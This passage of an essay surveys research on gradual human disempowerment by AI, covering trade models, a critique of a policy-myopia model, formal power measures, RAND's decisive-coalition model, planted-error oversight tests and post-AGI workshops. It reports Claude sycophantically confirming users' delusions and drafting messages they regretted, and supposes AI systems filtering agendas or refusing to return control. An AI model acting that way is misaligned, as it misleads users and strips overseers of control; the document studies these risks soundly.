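Other researchers work with far fewer agents and no language models. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) identifies every possible long-run outcome of trade between two agents, human or AI, and examines some larger economies. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives an example with two people and one AI. A person who buys the AI's service receives a benefit of 100. But the AI then spends the money on its own services, which are worth 1,000 to it each time, so the money never returns to the two people.

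Suppose the two people's services are worth only 10 to each other. If they pass one coin back and forth, each receives 10 every second round. By the eleventh purchase, each has gained more than the AI's service would have given them. If *g* is the weight a person gives to the next round compared with this one, buying from the other person is better when 10/(1 − *g*²) > 100, which means *g* is above about 0.95. Sufficiently patient people would keep trading with each other instead of buying the AI's better service.

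This is a rare formal result in which people keep an economy of their own without a law to protect it. It counts against the claim that competition must push them out. But nobody in the example can take the coin by force or buy the land where the two people live. The result therefore again depends on property being secure, an assumption Douglas wanted researchers to question.

### History and teamwork

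The historical projects have produced talks and essays. MacInnes and Patell's exchange about competing states came closest to research, since one speaker made a claim about history and the other named conditions under which it fails. A later workshop talk became the essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. The title refers to a prophecy that led many Xhosa people in southern Africa to kill their cattle in the 1850s, after which tens of thousands starved. The essay uses the case to argue that cultural evolution among AI systems would be an existential risk. The author chose this vivid example because it fits the argument. A test would need a set of cases chosen without knowing how they ended.

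Research on teams of people and AI is much further along, mostly because psychologists were already doing it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) defines synergy as a team doing better than either member alone. Many experiments have found little synergy, but one review of 124 studies found that participants learned whether their decisions had turned out well in only six. A doctor who never learns which diagnoses were right cannot discover when to overrule the software. The disappointing results may therefore reflect the design of the experiments more than people's abilities, and researchers can test this by repeating the experiments with feedback.

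If synergy remained rare even then, keeping people involved would often mean accepting worse decisions. The behavioral scientist Jason Collins raises this tension in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026). Research since the 1950s has shown that statistical prediction can beat human judgment in some fields. Collins has argued for handing over more decisions, but he also thinks the process could end with nobody in control.

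### Policy myopia

Subramanyam Sahoo extended the theory in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), which argues that governments lose control of AI because they attend to visible crises and neglect slow dangers. If the tax office's best analysts spend every year answering complaints about the latest scandal, they have no time to study how the software affects taxpayers. They lose the skill, and the office delegates more to the software. Sahoo adds that the software will keep applying values from the year someone wrote them down.

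Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might stop needing people. Sahoo usefully adds a reason why officials might be unable to reverse that even if they wanted to. He also names things to observe, such as how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations.

The mathematics adds much less. Sahoo represents people's capacity to challenge AI decisions as *C*, and calculates each year's value from the last:

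*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ(1 − δ*D*ₜ − α), where α applies only in years when the capacity goes unused.

*D* is the share of decisions that AI makes. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so a government that delegates everything and never practices loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. He reports that human capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With other values it takes 8 to 50 years but always happens, which he presents as a sign that the result is robust.

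The equation guarantees this result because nothing on its right-hand side can make *C* grow. It leaves out hiring, training and learning from mistakes. Sahoo also assumes that delegation rises as capacity falls, so any steady pressure to delegate eventually drives capacity to zero. Changing δ and α affects only how fast this happens. The equation also cannot produce the recovery he reports for his preferred reforms, so that result must depend on something he does not write down.

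Sahoo's version leaves out rebuilding, so it assumes that capacity can only fall. Suppose instead that the government rebuilds a fraction *r* of its missing capacity each year, which adds *r*(1 − *C*ₜ) to the equation. Capacity then settles at *r*/(*r* + *L*), where *L* is the yearly rate of loss, instead of falling toward zero. If *r* is 5% and *L* is the full 17%, about 23% of the original capacity survives indefinitely. If AI makes half the decisions and officials keep practicing, *L* is 4% and about 56% survives. Researchers could investigate whether 23% is enough to correct a bad system.

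The evidence for the numbers is also weak. Sahoo claims that complex skills decline by 10% to 20% a month without practice, citing a paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". He cites an article called "Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity" for losses when organizations change leaders.

His historical test has a similar problem. He reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages imply a total budget of about $175 billion, but the real one was in the trillions, so they may be shares of some smaller total. Even with correct figures, a change in spending after the 2008 financial crisis would not show what delegation to AI does.

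Sahoo acknowledges that the model ignores sudden change, that one country is too small a sample and that his parameters are uncertain. He proposes following at least ten institutions for 30 years or more. A quicker test would be to plant errors in the output of an agency's software each year and count how many the staff catch. If the staff kept catching the errors after years of delegating heavily to the software, his central claim would be in serious doubt.

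### Which strands behave like a program

The work on culture meets all four requirements. It includes finished studies whose predictions partly failed, and later work has taken up the double counting and the difficulty of reading people's preferences. Researchers outside the original team also cite the lock-in study, for example in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). Research on human–AI teams does nearly as well, but its questions come from psychology and its results would matter just as much without the idea of gradual disempowerment.

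Research on simulated societies has methods and many finished experiments, but few of the results so far bear on whether people would lose influence. The trade models could build on one another, and would be more relevant if they allowed theft or conquest. Work on history, positive futures and the interaction with other risks still consists of essays. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the organizers of the 2025 workshop wished they had asked speakers for more precise predictions, partly because this would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking was. Research on policy myopia has equations and a data set, but its model could not have produced a result that counted against its argument.

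By May 2026 the core literature was still mostly argument. Collins lists 19 readings, about half of them on the thesis itself and the rest on automation and the loss of skills, including papers from the 1980s and 1990s. Only one, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) by Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, is an empirical study that builds directly on the 2025 paper. *Who's in Charge?* examines conversations with the chatbot Claude and adds a step to the original argument, which is that people will compete with colleagues who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those colleagues win while letting the AI distort their judgment, important work could drift away from human values even though people still nominally do it.

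The most productive line of research, on feedback between chatbots and their users, tests only part of the argument. If Qiu and colleagues are wrong about that feedback, Kulveit and colleagues could drop one route to cultural disempowerment and keep everything they say about wages, armies and taxes. No comparable set of experiments tests the most important claim, that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them.

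## Measuring the loss of human influence

Suppose AI now writes all the code that a programmer used to write herself. A survey of AI use would record a rise from zero to 100% whether she had gained power or lost it. She may have gained a great deal, because she still decides what to build, understands how it works and finishes in a week what used to take her a year. Or her manager may expect ten new features a day, so that she approves code she has no time to read.

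*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, also uses AI-written code as its main example. It explains why many proposed measures fail to distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones, and recommends combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in each line of work.

Poverty researchers have struggled with a similar problem for much longer. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, called agency "inescapably plural in both concept and measurement". She drew on the economist Amartya Sen, who distinguished direct control from effective power. A taxi passenger gives up direct control of the car but still decides where it goes. Adoption figures show that the programmer has lost direct control over her code, but they don't measure effective power, which is the main concern in gradual disempowerment.

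### Counting what a person could do

AI researchers have two formal definitions that come closer to effective power. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the first in 2005 and called it empowerment:

Empowerment(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the person's present situation, *A* is her action and *S*′ is the situation that follows. *I* is the mutual information between *A* and *S*′, the number of bits an observer learns about the action by seeing the result. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. Engineers call this quantity a channel capacity, and normally use it to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. In this case, the action is the message sent and the later situation is the message received.

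If a woman stands in a hall with four doors to four different rooms, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, it falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If a guard takes her to the same room whichever door she picks, it is zero.

The formula does not account for whether anyone wants the outcomes. A patient who can choose among four colors of hospital gown has 2 bits of empowerment, while a patient who can accept or refuse a life-saving operation has only 1.

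The AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues brought goals into the calculation. Their measure, POWER, is the value a person could attain on average over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Each goal *R* gives every situation a score. *V*\* is the highest total score she could get from now on by pursuing that goal perfectly. Each period counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the score of her present situation, which she can no longer change. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per period.

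Suppose the woman in the hall will stay forever in whichever room she enters, and each goal gives each room a random score between 0 and 1. With *n* rooms, the best one scores *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. Her POWER is therefore 1/2 with one room and 4/5 with four. A researcher can also choose goals that people have, such as staying alive, and the operation then counts for more than the gowns. But the measured POWER depends on which goals the researcher includes.

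Both formulas fail if she doesn't know what her actions do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. If the remote has four buttons that work like the four doors, her empowerment is still 2 bits and her POWER is still 4/5. But if she gets only one press and has to guess which button to use, her expected score is 1/2, the same as if she had no choice. An AI that tried to maximize either number might add more buttons without explaining what they do.

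One remedy is to ask how well people can predict a system. An artist with a particular picture in mind can paint it, but when she types prompts into an image generator, she mostly picks from what comes out. A commenter on the post compared a piano with a programming language for sound waves. The language offers a larger choice of outcomes because it can produce any sound, including the small fraction a piano can make, but most people could make far more of the music they want at a piano.

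This suggests measuring what people achieve with the knowledge they have, which requires an experiment. Researchers could ask the programmer to build a particular feature, have her predict how the finished code will behave in twenty unusual cases, and then run it. If she predicts well, she probably controls the result even though she typed none of the code.

Such a test would still cover only one person's control over her own work. A retiree in an automated economy could have very high POWER, because she has a wide choice of homes, meals and holidays, yet have no influence over how her country is run. Researchers have to look at collective decisions to detect that lack of influence.

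### Who can settle a decision

RAND, an American policy research organization, published a model of collective decisions in April 2026. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) wrote in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They borrowed from social choice theory the idea of a decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any member would leave it unable to settle the choice.

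Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In a hypothetical example that is not RAND's, a town council of five humans decides by majority. Any three members can settle a vote, so there are 10 minimal decisive coalitions, all entirely human.

The council then gives each of four AI systems a vote. A majority is now five votes out of nine, and the number of minimal coalitions rises to 126.

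| People in the coalition | AI systems in the coalition | Number of such coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 |
| 2 | 3 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |

The five people still hold most of the votes, but they can settle a question without any AI system's vote only if they all agree. With a fifth AI voter, a majority would be six out of ten, so the people could no longer form one on their own. With a sixth, the AI systems could outvote all five people by voting together.

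Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement, because AI systems gain decision-making power. They describe two others, including human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the original council automated the work of two members and abolished their seats, any two of the remaining three could settle a vote. All three minimal coalitions would still be entirely human, so only their number and size would show the change.

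In AI agenda control, an AI system influences which options people see. Suppose the original five members keep all the votes, but an AI system selects the proposals that reach them. Counting votes alone, there are still 10 all-human coalitions. But nothing can pass unless the AI system lists it, so each coalition consists of three people and the AI system, and none is all-human. An analyst who didn't know about the filter would miss this. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle mechanism, because people would not even know about the options the AI had excluded.

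The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If this coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator, as *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) defines the term in a related branch of mathematics. But the end state is a useful warning only to someone who also checks who is in the coalition. If the original council required unanimity, its only minimal coalition would be all five people, and it would be decisive for everything. Few people would say these five had lost their influence, since each could block any proposal.

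Counting coalitions also treats every voter as independent. If the four AI systems are copies of one model and always vote together, they need just one person to join them. If each of the five people is equally likely to agree or disagree with them, the AI systems lose only when all five disagree, in 1 vote out of 32. If instead the four always vote as the mayor tells them, she controls five of the nine votes and can decide every vote alone. The table is the same for both councils, even though AI dominates the first and a person dominates the second.

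This matters for RAND's recommendation that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure. If the law required at least one person in each coalition, the nine-member council would already comply, even though its AI bloc wins 31 of 32 votes. A stricter minimum, such as three people, would give much better protection.

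A list of coalitions does not capture persuasion or dependence. If the four AI systems had no votes but wrote such convincing advice that the council always followed it, there would still be 10 all-human coalitions. A council can vote to switch off the software that runs its water supply, but the vote has little effect if no employee can run the pumps without it. Much of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe also has nothing to do with voting. A tax clerk can use discretion and a customer can shop elsewhere without forming a coalition. The metrics suit a parliament or company board much better than a market or a culture, although Moon and Boudreaux consider them applicable to a wide variety of decisions.

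Boudreaux suggested tracking other trends that would cover some of this: how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI has authority over one task or many. He also gave three reasons why people might be unable to regain control. The AI systems in charge might refuse to give it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions might be too costly and complex. The coalition model accounts for only the first. Researchers would also need to measure people's skills and the cost of removing AI to know how close an institution is to the point of no return.

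RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as existing tests assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack. But a model's effect depends heavily on where people use it. One council might let a model make its decisions while another uses the same model only to type documents, so an audit would have to cover the institution as well as the model.

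### What 1.5 million conversations contain

*Who's in Charge?* instead examines what AI does to individual people. Two of its four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the team had access to real conversations. They analyzed 1.5 million of these from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, using software that summarizes conversations in groups so that researchers don't have to read individual ones.

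*Who's in Charge?* defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. The paper illustrates this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her, without her noticing, into caring less about nature than she really does. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates her position, and she could send it because she is short of time.

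A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A conversation would count as severe if Claude confirmed someone's delusion about a government plot, or if a user told Claude that she trusted only its ethical guidance.

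| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

Of the three severe kinds, potential to distort beliefs was the most common, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind daily.

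The rates varied a lot by subject. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which was the largest category at around 40% of all use.

When Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with her and rarely by inventing facts. In some conversations, it confirmed a user's suspicion that relatives or officials were stalking her, and her claims grew more elaborate with each confirmation. In others, it wrote complete messages to a partner or relative, which the user apparently sent with little or no change. Some users came back to say they regretted sending them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", but users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them.

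The percentages are less precise than they look. The classifier came within one level of a human rater's judgment more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated severe would still count as a match. Because severe cases are so rare, small errors can greatly change their measured rate. Wrongly rating one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Other errors push the rates down, since the first model removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and most people who regret something never tell the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* warns readers not to treat its rates as definitive. They also apply only to Claude, and other chatbots have different users and behave differently.

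The method can't track one person across conversations, which is a serious limitation for studying a gradual process. The paper suggests that small distortions compound over time, since someone who acts on a false belief ends up in situations that reflect it, but a week of separate conversations can't confirm this.

This study differs most from the 2025 argument in how it defines disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* does not count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Its example is sailors who forget how to navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. This sensibly avoids counting every convenience as a loss, but the definition leaves out a person's position in society. The paper notes that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation. A laid-off clerk who understands exactly what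 has happened to her and responds in the way she thinks right would not be disempowered at all. The people of a whole country could lose their influence over its government and economy without being counted as disempowered.

### Why asking people may not be enough

It would be much cheaper to ask people whether they feel in control, and *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* includes self-report among its possible measures. The answers would be worth having, but they may be misleading. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that repeated dealings with a very capable AI could reduce a person's ability to affect the world without reducing her feeling of control.

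Some evidence suggests that people like interactions that might harm them. Claude's users can rate a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which people had actually adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average only where users had acted or judged against their own values. Many of these users had said they regretted it, so the ratings reflect harm mainly when the user has already noticed it.

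Opinion surveys about AI in government are hard to interpret for a related reason. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked people what kinds of help they would like with decisions in their communities. For spending local taxes, 47.8% chose AI and 28.0% chose humans, and for local services, 46.7% chose AI and 35.8% chose humans. CIP distinguishes "democratic surrender", in which AI fully replaces human decisions, from "democratic empowerment", in which people use it as a tool. A resident who wants AI to explain the town budget and one who wants it to write the budget could both say they prefer AI assistance.

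Boudreaux told his interviewer that his agency had in many ways grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations. But he writes down his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. He treats his own sense of ease as unreliable evidence, and researchers using a questionnaire would have to treat respondents' sense of ease the same way.

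### Putting power into an index

If no single measure is enough, researchers could combine several. Douglas's list of projects called for indicators of lost influence. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud described the field as still in its "beta" stage. Wiblin's summary lists a Gradual Disempowerment Index among the emerging projects and describes it as an initiative to track how much agency people are losing over time. The summary gives no owner, method, list of indicators or publication date for the index, so on that evidence it is still a plan.

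In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues made a more detailed proposal on a related subject, a measure of how power is shifting among the groups involved in AI, such as technology companies, academia and civil society. They hope it will do for AI what the Human Development Index did for economic policy, which was to draw attention beyond income and growth.

Kim and colleagues follow a handbook by the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development and the European Commission's research center, which divides building an index into ten steps. Later steps include choosing data, filling gaps in it, deciding how much each indicator should count, and testing how far the result depends on those decisions. They concentrate on the first step, a theory of what to measure, and suggest some example indicators. For the remaining steps, they recommend a process modeled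 on the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded.

Their theory starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Later critics pointed out that power can also keep a subject off the agenda, as in RAND's agenda control, or influence what people want. The ten firms' owners were influenced in this last way. They came to care less about a human-run economy, and neither a count of votes nor a survey of satisfaction would detect that change.

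The AI Power Disparity Index would measure the power of groups of people and organizations. Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded the power of algorithms. If influence moved from the public to a few companies, the index should rise. If it then moved from those companies' executives to their AI systems, the companies would look as powerful as before. The index would therefore help track the concentration of power, but it would not show whether people as a whole were losing it.

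Any index also needs weights, and these can determine whether it rises or falls. Suppose an index from 0 to 1 has only two parts, people's influence over government and their influence at work. Over ten years, the first falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the second rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the parts count equally, the index falls from 0.75 to 0.70. If work counts three times as much as government, it rises from about 0.68 to 0.75. The choice of weights depends on which kind of influence matters more, and experts can't settle that by collecting more data.

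Development researchers have built an index of empowerment that works in the field. Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues (2019), in *Development of the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)*, combined indicators of intrinsic agency (roughly, a woman's sense of her own worth and abilities), instrumental agency (her power to act on decisions) and collective agency (what she can do together with others). Agricultural projects helped to identify and test the indicators. Users can break the score down by indicator or by group to see where it comes from and judge which losses matter.

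A gradual disempowerment index could copy this design. Malapit and colleagues compared women with men in the same communities and found women more disempowered. But if nearly everyone loses influence at once, there is no similar group to compare them with, so researchers would have to compare people with their own past. That requires measurements from before the loss.

General measures of human agency could supply a baseline, but they are also at an early stage. In *Constructing General Human Agency Indicators (GHAIs) and a General Personal Agency Scale*, D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn (2024) called agency an "ambiguous and underoperationalized construct", meaning that social scientists have not agreed on what it is or adequately worked out how to measure it. They built preliminary indicators from an existing survey of Americans in midlife. Repeating those questions every few years might reveal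 changes in individual agency, though self-reports can be unreliable.

### Two series that already exist

Until someone builds an index, researchers have to work with figures collected for other purposes. Counts of AI use, such as the tax agency's list of 225 uses, are the easiest to find, but they are better suited to providing evidence against the hypothesis than for it. An office that uses no AI has not handed its decisions to AI, but an office that uses a lot may not have either. Two other data series come closer to measuring influence.

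The first measure is labor's share of national income, which is near 60% in the United States. It bears directly on the 2025 argument because it reflects how much the economy still needs human work. If AI became very widespread and labor's share stayed the same for decades, the economic part of the argument would look much weaker. A lasting fall to 30% would suggest that this dependence on human work was disappearing.

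Labor's share does not measure how many people the economy depends on. Suppose a company dismisses 100 clerks who earn $50,000 each and hires two AI engineers for $2.5 million each. Its wage bill is $5 million before and after, so labor's share is unchanged, although 98 fewer people have work they could threaten to withhold. The share could also fall late, if wages rise before they collapse. It also does not depend on who owns the machines, so a fall to 30% would mean something quite different in a country where every household owned part of them.

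The second series comes from Claude's users. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so *Who's in Charge?* could compare more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment increased in the summer and fell again at the end of the period.

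People talked to Claude more about the riskiest subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects explains at most part of the rise. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and a new model alone should have caused a more sudden jump. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles.

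A change in who leaves ratings could produce the trend. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. Of these, 500 are complaints that Claude got something wrong and 20, or 2% of the total, have disempowerment potential. A year later, Claude makes fewer mistakes, so there are only 100 complaints and everything else is the same. The 20 conversations are now 3.3% of 600. The rate has risen by two-thirds without any change in how Claude affects people. *Who's in Charge?* raises this possibility and does not attribute the increase to any single cause.

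The series is still useful because a sharp rise gives Anthropic a reason to look more closely. To find out whether people are losing influence, the company could sample a fixed number of ordinary conversations every month, whether or not users rated them, and score them all with the same classifier. It would also need to follow some users for years, with their consent, and ask how their decisions turned out.

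### Planting errors

Boudreaux's suggestion to track how often people override AI runs into the programmer's problem again. Suppose two clerks in the tax office each reject 2% of the software's recommendations, and the software is wrong 2% of the time. The first clerk reads every case and rejects exactly the wrong ones. The second picks 2% at random so that her manager will think she is paying attention. The first clerk catches every error and the second catches about one in fifty, despite their identical override rates.

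An office can tell the two apart by planting errors in the software's recommendations. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes this as a way to expose "rubber-stamping", in which a person formally approves an AI's decisions without really judging them. The office also has to include cases that it knows are right, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch all the planted errors. A simple score is

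score = share of wrong cases rejected − share of right cases rejected.

The careful clerk scores 1. The clerk who picks at random scores 0, and so would one who approved or rejected everything.

A reliable result requires many planted cases. A clerk who misses 6% of errors will still catch all of 50 planted ones about 5% of the time. An office that handles millions of returns would need a larger test before it could trust her with all of them. The office would also have to withdraw the planted cases before any taxpayer received a letter. If clerks knew that tests were frequent, they would probably read more carefully. That would make the score a poor guide to offices that don't run such tests, but it would improve the work, so an office might sensibly keep testing all the time.

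The choice of errors matters most. A wrong sum is easy to plant and recognize, but it is much harder to plant a recommendation that follows every rule and is still unfair to a taxpayer with unusual circumstances. A commenter on the post warned that such tests would concentrate on expected, easily defined failures and ignore why institutions fail to act on errors they could catch. A clerk may notice a mistake and say nothing for fear of legal liability, or she may report it and wait months for an answer.

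A better test would follow the planted case after the clerk flags it, with the office recording whether her manager agreed, whether anyone corrected the decision, and how many days the correction took. If clerks caught 95% of the errors but managers corrected only 10% of those, people would understand the system well but have little power over it.

RAND recommends that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which planted errors don't test. An office could do this by switching off the software for one day a year, counting how many cases the staff finished, and having experienced officials check a sample of them. The first day might be slow simply because nobody had practiced. If the office needed longer every year to reach the same number of correct decisions, it would be losing the ability to do the work without the software, even if its staff still caught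 every planted error.

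## Workshops, other organizations and funding

David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, who wrote the 2025 paper with two others, organized a workshop in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, during that year's ICML conference. The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, where Duvenaud holds a chair, supported it. A second workshop followed in San Diego in December, and the organizers of the series planned a third for Berkeley in May 2026. The workshops were meant to bring in people who knew more about states, markets and history than most AI researchers do.

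### Thirteen talks in Vancouver

The announcement of the first event, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed political theory, economics, history and mechanism design (the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good collective result) among its subjects. The organizers wanted to know what roles people could play once AI surpassed them, and whether any good arrangement would be stable. Participants came from universities, companies, governments and philanthropy, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Ten of the thirteen talks lasted eight minutes or less.

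Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, gave the longest talk, "Can Goodness Compete?". He asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", his name for beings that want to use all resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. Suppose locusts and a kinder society start with equal wealth. The locusts reinvest everything and grow 10% a year, while the kinder society spends a little on music and on care for the old, and grows 9%. Even if the locusts never attack, the kinder society's share of the wealth falls from 50% to 29% after a century and to about 1% after five.

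In his notes on the talk, Schaeffer recorded one possible reply, the "strategy stealing" assumption that good agents can copy whatever works for bad ones. The kinder society could then reinvest everything now and enjoy the proceeds later. But it could not copy a strategy that its values forbid, such as breaking treaties, and its members would live much like locusts in the meantime. The parties could also foresee the result and agree to limit their competition, though according to Schaeffer's notes the chance of that is "not at all clear".

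Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, assumed that future beings would differ enormously in intelligence and power, and took parents and children as his model for healthy relations between unequals. Parents look after a toddler who contributes nothing to the household, so if AI systems cared about people in the same way, people could do well even if nobody needed their work. An audience member asked how to get such love and care started, which is the difficult part. Human parents have a long evolutionary history of caring for their young, and children eventually learn to look after themselves, but AI systems would have no such history and the people in their care would not outgrow the need for it.

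Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of the research organization Transluce, made the more concrete proposal of flooding the internet with high-quality examples of AI acting on good values, so that later models would learn from them. The Sydney persona spread unintentionally in this way from one company's chatbot into other companies' models, which makes it plausible that the examples would have some effect. They would do less to address the incentives of whoever runs the model, since a company can still train the model to do whatever sells.

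Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, argued that corporations already pose an alignment problem, because the law has to make them serve the public good. An audience member suggested studying how companies come to act against their own shareholders, and what people have done to stop it. The dispute over aligned advisers still lacks an example of owners who knowingly lost control, and corporate history might supply one.

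Other speakers dealt with smaller parts of the problem. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford compared the AI capabilities that strengthen states with those that strengthen citizens. Tianyi Qiu presented the work on feedback between chatbots and their users. MacInnes and Patell disagreed about competing states. Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope, a program of the Foresight Institute, described two futures in more detail. In one, countries coordinate to keep AI as a tool and limit systems that act on their own. In the other, many groups develop defensive technology without a central authority.

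Duvenaud concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. A speaker with six minutes could hardly have described such a path in enough detail to persuade him. His standard is also demanding, and he is unusually pessimistic. In his August 2025 interview with Wiblin, he gave a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. But his verdict is informative, because he and the other organizers chose the speakers and he had good reason to present the event as a success.

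He also worried that the event might make it seem "like experts are calmly handling the situation", he told the Schwartz Reisman Institute. He had hoped that more people would instead realize "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there". In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he considered a conference about the lack of a plan and whether people should panic more, but he thought it would be unproductive and attract little attention. He asked readers for a better idea.

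### San Diego and Berkeley

Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) announced the second workshop in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*. It took place on 3 December 2025, during the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and was free but invitation-only. Kulveit was again an organizer. Maria Kostylew joined the team, as did Stephen Casper, who had spoken in Vancouver about AI models that anyone can download.

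The organizers asked participants to assume that AI would eventually transform society and that people would be able to control or align it. The second assumption ruled out a takeover by misaligned AI, which kept the discussion on gradual disempowerment. Not all participants believed this assumption. Some thought alignment would be easy and wanted to solve the problems that remained. Others thought it would be hard and hoped that these further problems would persuade people to stop developing AGI.

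The three themes were economics, culture and governance, roughly as in the 2025 paper. The draft program included Anton Korinek on the economics of transformative AI and Atoosa Kasirzadeh on taking human power seriously. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind planned to speak about resisting disempowerment, and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic about when AI replaces workers and when it assists them.

One subject was the cost of a universal basic income, often proposed as the answer to lost wages. Paying $1,000 a month to each of eight billion people would cost $96 trillion a year, most of what the world economy now produces. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same payments would take up less than a tenth of it. They would then be affordable, but timing would still be a problem, because governments would have to either commit to the payments before the growth happened or introduce them afterward,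 when the recipients might have little bargaining power left.

Korinek also warned participants that relative prices matter more than whether AI makes goods cheaper. If land becomes ten times more expensive, a family with a fixed income could have nowhere to live, even if food and entertainment cost almost nothing.

One organizer observed afterward that people who became more optimistic seemed to do so mainly because they saw others working hard on the problem, while those who became more pessimistic had mostly been thinking about the problem themselves. This is an impression from one event, and the more optimistic people may simply have talked to one another more. But if it is correct, the workshop reassured people in the way Duvenaud had feared, because the number of people working on a question is weak evidence that any of them has an answer.

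The organizers thought participants had at least begun to agree on useful ways to approach the subject, though nobody yet had a good account of how the world could be pleasant for people after AGI. One participant, who was less impressed, complained that there had been little specific, technical discussion of economics and politics. He thought this was mostly because it is nobody's job to think about these questions, and less because they are difficult.

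The San Diego workshop mainly produced recordings. Duvenaud wrote that the organizers had begun to publish videos and transcripts, starting with Korinek's talk on the economics of transformative AI. The Vancouver talks are also online. Readers can check what the speakers claimed, but few of the talks led to a paper that others could test. Qiu's study, one of the few with data, existed before he presented it.

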